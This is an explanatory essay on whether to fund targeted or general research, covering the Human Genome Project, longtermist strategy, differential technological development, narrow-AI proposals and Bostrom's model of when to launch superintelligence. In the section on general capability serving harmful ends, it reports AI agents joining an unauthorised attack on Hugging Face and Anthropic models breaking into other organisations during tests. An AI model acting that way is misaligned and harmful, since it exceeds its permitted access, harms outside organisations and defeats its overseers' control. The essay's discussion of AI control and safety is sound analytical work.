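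The results of weapons research spread in a similar way. More than 80 per cent of Hindsight's events were used in more than one weapon system, even though the military had sponsored most of them to meet particular needs.

### What spillover means for the two routes

Spillover makes the targeted route more valuable to someone with many goals. Without it, a 20 per cent gain on one of a funder's twenty diseases only matches a 1 per cent gain on all of them. If spillover brings the other nineteen an equal benefit in total, a general gain would have to be 2 per cent to match.

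Spillover into other diseases has no value to a funder who cares about only one. About half of the patents will help other people's goals, although this funder may also benefit from research that others pay for. The funder with twenty diseases will benefit from some of the spillover, but some will help diseases outside the twenty.

The same finding also supports the general route. If research funded for one disease so often helps with others, research chosen for its usefulness across many diseases might help even more. Azoulay and colleagues compared different amounts of funding rather than different kinds, so they did not test this.

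NIH grants are also less targeted than they sound. Most of the money goes to basic research, and only about a third to clinical research. The National Cancer Institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos, which could also help researchers studying ageing or tissue regrowth. A trial of one drug for one cancer would probably be much less useful to other fields.

The distinction between basic and applied work may matter less than Hindsight and TRACES suggested. In a related study, described in *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), three of the same researchers found no significant difference in how often basic and applied grants contributed to patents.

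### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project improved the tools for reading DNA before doing most of the reading. It began in 1990 and aimed to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA within 15 years. Reading DNA then cost a few dollars a letter. At $3 a letter, the whole genome would have cost $9 billion.

The planners therefore spent the early years mostly on mapping the genome, studying simpler organisms and improving methods. By 1998, about halfway through the schedule, laboratories had finished only a few per cent of the human sequence. By late 2002, sequencing cost less than 9 cents a letter. The project finished in 2003, two years early, and cost the US government about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, slightly less than planned.

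The cost of sequencing a genome kept falling. In 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the NIH, started a programme to bring it down to $1,000 and spent about $230 million on new methods over the next decade. The table uses the institute's estimates, which leave out the cost of developing the technology and interpreting the results.

| Date | Cost of reading one human genome | Cost halved since the previous date every |
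|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| July 2011 | $10,500 | 5 months |
| May 2022 | $525 | 30 months |

A forecast that extended the trend from 2001 to 2007 would have put the price of sequencing a genome in 2011 at about $1.5 million, more than 100 times the actual price. One based on the trend from 2007 to 2011 would have underestimated later prices just as badly.

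Celera Genomics shows the value of waiting for better tools. It was founded in 1998, after the public Human Genome Project had begun, and bought faster machines that had just come on the market. In June 2000, it announced a draft of the genome together with the public project. Celera spent only roughly $300 million, partly because it could also use the public project's data.

Researchers who looked for one gene at a time found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, before the Human Genome Project began, and a major breast cancer gene in 1994. Finding the Huntington's disease gene took ten years after the first clue to its location in 1983. When the project began, scientists knew of fewer than 100 genes that cause disease. By 2003, partly because of the project's maps, they knew of more than 1,400.

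Finding a gene was often only a small part of developing a treatment. The first drug to correct the faulty protein in cystic fibrosis won approval in 2012, 23 years after the gene's discovery, and it helped only about 4 per cent of patients. A drug combination that could help about 90 per cent followed in 2019. Cheaper sequencing in the 1980s would have shortened the search for the gene but not most of the drug development that followed.

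Directed work could also succeed without the complete human genome. The leukaemia drug Gleevec drew on decades of publicly funded research into gene mutations and cell signalling, and American regulators approved it in 2001, two years before the Human Genome Project finished.

Sequencing has been most valuable for problems that nobody could have named in 1990. One was COVID-19, which no programme against a particular disease could have prepared for. In January 2020, within weeks of the first known cases, scientists in China published the genome of the virus that causes it, and Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days.

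The project is still only one case, and a favourable one. Its goal was clear, anyone could measure the cost per letter, and companies were already selling automatic sequencing machines when it started. Those machines would have improved without it, so the project brought gains forward but was not responsible for all of them. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which also tried to build shared tools for a whole field, was less successful. It began in 2013 with the hope of simulating a human brain within ten years, and ended in 2023 without doing so, after spending about €600 million.

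### Broad and targeted attempts over centuries

Beckstead considered much longer periods. He distinguished an action's proximate benefits, which come fairly soon and are easy to foresee, from its ripple effects, which spread from person to person and generation to generation. A broad attempt to shape the distant future relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail, whereas a targeted attempt aims at particular ones. *Planning For A Distant Future* (2018), a blog post on a list of his examples, classes nuclear disarmament, cuts in carbon emissions and research on friendly AI as highly targeted. Telling people how important the distant future is counts as moderately targeted.

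A common argument for broad attempts is that they have the better record. Besides Beckstead's and Branwen's examples from 1500, the EA Forum entry quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, who imagines an altruist in 1800. This person would not have known most of modern physics, biology, economics or game theory, and would almost certainly have chosen the wrong specific problem, but might have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and good institutions would matter. According to the entry, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had made the same kind of argument decades earlier, using Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx as examples.

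The argument for broad efforts is prone to survivorship bias, because people remember the ones that worked, such as science and mass education, more than the ones that failed. In 1928, dozens of countries signed a pact renouncing war, and by 1941 most of the great powers among them were fighting. Inventors of universal languages hoped to help nations understand one another, but few people learned the languages.

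Broad efforts have also involved far more people than targeted ones. Suppose a million people work on broad improvements and produce a million units of benefit, while ten people make targeted attempts and one of them produces 50 units. Most of the benefit in the historical record will come from the broad work, even though the targeted group achieved five units per person and the broad group only one. Someone choosing between the two approaches needs to know the benefit per person, and nobody has those figures for past work.

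Another weakness is that hardly anyone before the twentieth century made a serious targeted attempt to affect the distant future, and the people in the examples from 1500 and 1800 are imaginary. Even if five real attempts had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, because at that rate five failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. Some targeted attempts did succeed. Edward Jenner, a contemporary of Tomasik's imaginary altruist from 1800, correctly predicted in 1801 that vaccination would wipe out smallpox.

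Ord objects that most of the risk to civilisation now comes from recent technologies. His objection is stronger where scientists can measure the danger. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the gases, and scientists expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. An altruist in 1800 could not have detected that problem, let alone solved it. But nobody knows which dangers people today are missing.

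Ord also notes that broad efforts receive tens of thousands of times as much money as narrow ones. If results grow as the square root of spending, and broad efforts have 10,000 times the money, the next dollar spent on them achieves only a hundredth as much as it would if both had equal funding. Even a much better record would then not make broad efforts the better place for extra money. This argument is weaker if very few narrow projects are worth funding. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, consider whether people have only a few ways to improve the distant future or many, and reach no firm conclusion.

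Tracing an invention's history further back also favours broad efforts almost automatically. The last 20 years before an invention show mostly engineering. A century shows basic science, and 500 years show universities, printing and trade, which contributed to nearly everything. Their wide influence doesn't show that one more university would have brought any particular invention much closer. The funder hopes for cures within 10 or 20 years, so centuries of history have little bearing on how to divide the $2 billion. They matter more to someone who wants to help people in 2500 and can't tell what will threaten them.

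## When general capability also serves harmful ends

General capability is useful against threats that nobody can name yet, but it can also help create them. Knowing more about how viruses spread can help people start an epidemic as well as stop one. An AI system's capability serves whatever goals the system has, even if people meant to give it different ones. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three other organisations during tests.

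### Making people cleverer before making them better

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised this objection to cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that improve people's thinking. Harris summarises their argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* before criticising it. Persson and Savulescu argued that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Cleverer people would speed up science, which would let small groups or even individuals kill millions with nuclear or biological weapons. Very few people would want to, but a large population is bound to include some. They therefore thought it urgent to find ways to improve people's moral character, which they called moral enhancement.

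Suppose 1 person in 100 million, or 80 people worldwide, would use such a weapon. If 1 person in 10,000 has the means, and having the means is unrelated to wanting to use them, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If better science gives the means to 1 person in 100, the expected number rises to 0.8. Moral enhancement would have to reduce the 80 to fewer than one to cancel this increase. But restricting access to dangerous materials would work just as well, and governments already try to do this with enriched uranium.

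Harris points out that incompetent people with such weapons are dangerous too. Persson and Savulescu agree in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, and reply that they had called moral enhancement necessary, not sufficient. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, Harris also considers cognitive enhancement the best defence against disaster.

Other critics doubt that moral enhancement can come first. Fenton argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* that moral enhancement may depend on the scientific progress that Persson and Savulescu fear. Gordon and Ragonese add in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement could therefore delay moral enhancement as well as life-saving research. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), Carter and Gordon doubt that the two kinds of enhancement can be separated, because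 thinking well partly depends on certain moral qualities.

These replies weaken the case for a fixed order, but not the worry about the few people who want to cause harm. Today's drugs raise intelligence too little to affect that danger much. AI could matter more, because it can give expert help to people with little training.

### Choosing what to speed up

Bostrom proposed a less demanding answer in 2002, which he called differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, he wanted to do more work on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible.

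The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if nobody can prevent a dangerous one. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in year 8 and a defence against it in year 10, leaving people unprotected for two years. If both arrive three years sooner, people are still unprotected for two years, from year 5 to year 7, but if only the defence arrives two years sooner, there is no gap.

General capability can also serve harmful ends, which is a reason to prefer the targeted route even when the general route would reach the goals sooner. Someone who pays for a vaccine knows roughly what they are speeding up, but someone who makes all biologists more productive also speeds up work they might wish to delay. This advantage is smaller when protective and dangerous research overlap, as when developing a vaccine requires experiments that may also show how to make a virus more harmful.

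### Moving everything forward by a year

Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) argues that the case for speeding up every kind of progress overlooks how humanity's future ends. The case is that if science, technology, institutions and values all moved a year ahead, people in each later year would live as well as people would otherwise have lived one year later, so the benefit appears to last.

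The table shows a hypothetical world in which life gets better by one unit a year until a catastrophe ends it. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time, which here is the sum of the yearly values.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
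| A year ahead, catastrophe on the same date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, catastrophe a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

If the catastrophe has a fixed date, as an asteroid strike would, progress replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 6. But if progress causes the catastrophe, for example by leading to a weapon that soon kills everyone, people lose the year worth 1 and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

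Nobody knows which kind of ending is more likely, so Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad. In the table, being a year ahead is worthwhile if the chance of a fixed date is above 1 in 6. If the last years will be ten times as good as the present, a 1 in 10 chance is enough. The answer also changes if the skipped year is bad on balance. Someone who thinks the suffering of farm animals now outweighs everything good in the world, and that progress will end that suffering, would want to skip ahead even if the catastrophe came sooner.

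The argument applies only when everything advances together, so it hardly applies to the funder's cures. A cure for one disease improves lives without bringing a new weapon much closer. Cleverer researchers or more capable AI come closer to advancing everything, though they still speed up some fields much more than others. Ord suggests looking for the kinds of progress that are worth advancing. But he warns that if progress as a whole is harmful and some parts of it are good, the rest must be even worse than average, which could be a reason to slow them down.

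### When greater capability makes people safer

Greater capability can also help people notice dangers and pay for protection. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, an online discussion, cites an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell. In the model, as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety. The most dangerous period comes when a society can already build catastrophic weapons but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might increase the chance of long-term survival by shortening that period, even if it temporarily raises the risk.

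Suppose the dangerous period lasts 50 years and carries a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, or 22 per cent in total. If growth shortens the period to 25 years without changing the yearly risk, the total falls to 12 per cent. But if the danger comes from particular experiments, and faster growth causes the same number to be run in half the time, the yearly risk doubles and the total is still 22 per cent. If safety also depends on slow work such as negotiating treaties, the total could exceed 22 per cent.

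So the reply works best for dangers that last until people can deal with them, and worst for dangers that come with each new invention. It also works better for accidental harm than for conflict. Nobody wanted to destroy the ozone layer, so once chemists understood the problem, governments had good reason to solve it. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb were among the most capable people of their time, and many knew how dangerous it would be, but they went ahead largely because they feared Germany would build one first.

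### Getting the benefits from narrower AI

Some researchers hope to get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building a system that could pursue harmful goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task such as translating a document or designing a part. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI could keep improving AI without any single system rewriting itself. Together, the services could do everything a superintelligent agent could, while people decided what to use them for.

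In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, considers AI systems much easier to control when they have only one or two of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A protein-folding program, for example, is highly capable but narrow, and does nothing unless someone runs it. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that are strong in all three, at least until people know how to control them. His proposals include limits on the computing power used to train and run a model, and strict legal liability for developers who combine the three properties.

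In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would be intelligent but have no agency or goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain what the system observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system could help scientists choose experiments. It could also supervise AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

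Narrower systems may be less capable, and general models have already overtaken specialist ones at programming contests. A system that only answers questions also leaves the follow-up work to people. It might tell the funder which drug to test, but an agent could also recruit hospitals and chase missing data. This matters because trials take up so much of the time.

Competition makes it harder to accept weaker performance. A company that sells only tools may lose customers to one that sells agents, and governments worry similarly about rival countries. Aguirre answers that no country gains by being first to build something it can't control. His argument is persuasive only to governments that believe they would lose control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

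Limits on computing power would also need regular tightening. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient every year, a model that needs ten times the permitted computing power today will fit under the limit in about two years.

People can also combine narrow systems into a general one. A program that repeatedly queries a question-answering system for the next action, and then carries it out, is an agent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger, so their proposal still relies on controlling who can use the system and how. Drexler's services could form an agent similarly, although dividing a job into separate services would give people more places to check the work.

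Narrow systems aren't always safe either. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues at a small drug company made an AI model that normally avoided toxic molecules search for them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these chemicals, and producing them takes skill and equipment that the model didn't provide. But the funder's drug-discovery AI could be misused in the same way.

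### How long to wait for superintelligence

Delaying advanced AI to make it safer also means more deaths if that AI would cure diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence could cut death rates at all ages to those of healthy 20-year-olds. That would raise the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today from about 40 years to about 1,400.

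If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, and $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any risk below 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In his basic model, life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

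$$P^{*} = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

- $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40.
- $m_1$ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- $k$ is how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, $k$ is about 0.105.

If the risk is already below $P^{*}$, the model favours launching at once. The table applies the formula to three starting risks.

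| Risk falls each year by | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety research is fast, because the risk soon falls, and often when it is slow, because waiting reduces the risk little. Other assumptions can change the best wait greatly. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. If extra years also matter less to people who already expect long lives,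 the best wait is 4.4 years.

A more detailed version assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, and slows down after they solve the easier problems. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. The best pause before release is then 9 months if today's risk is 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests can improve the plan if developers are willing to wait when a system fails.

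Bostrom recognises that a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early, move development to secret military projects, or become permanent. A leading developer could pause alone while it stayed ahead, but he thinks any lead is now only a few months.

### Who counts, and who decides

Bostrom's calculations include only the interests of people who already exist. Under the simple version, people in 1500 should have accepted a 96 per cent chance of extinction in return for a 4 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, although hardly anyone alive today would then have been born. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar objection about earlier generations. Bostrom replied to critics that he wasn't defending this moral view as the whole truth, and that it could be part of a more plausible one.

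Counting future people can make the wait much longer. Suppose the aim is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, and dangers other than AI carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after 38 years, when that risk has fallen to about 0.9 per cent. The basic model, which counts only existing people's years of life, gives a wait of 9 years.

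In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström also objects that the paper mostly measures people's welfare and leaves out much of what they want, such as a future for humanity after their own deaths. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction for the chance to live for a thousand years, though he cites no survey. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

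Even if only existing people count, work on particular diseases can change the best date to launch superintelligence. Bostrom notes that effective treatments for ageing, developed without superintelligence, would make a much longer wait worthwhile. In the basic model, if better medicine halved the death rate, it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to 10 per cent instead of 19. If the risk started at 50 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, that would mean waiting 15 years instead of 9. Twenty cures would probably reduce the death rate by much less than half, but with each one, fewer people would die in each year spent waiting for safer AI.
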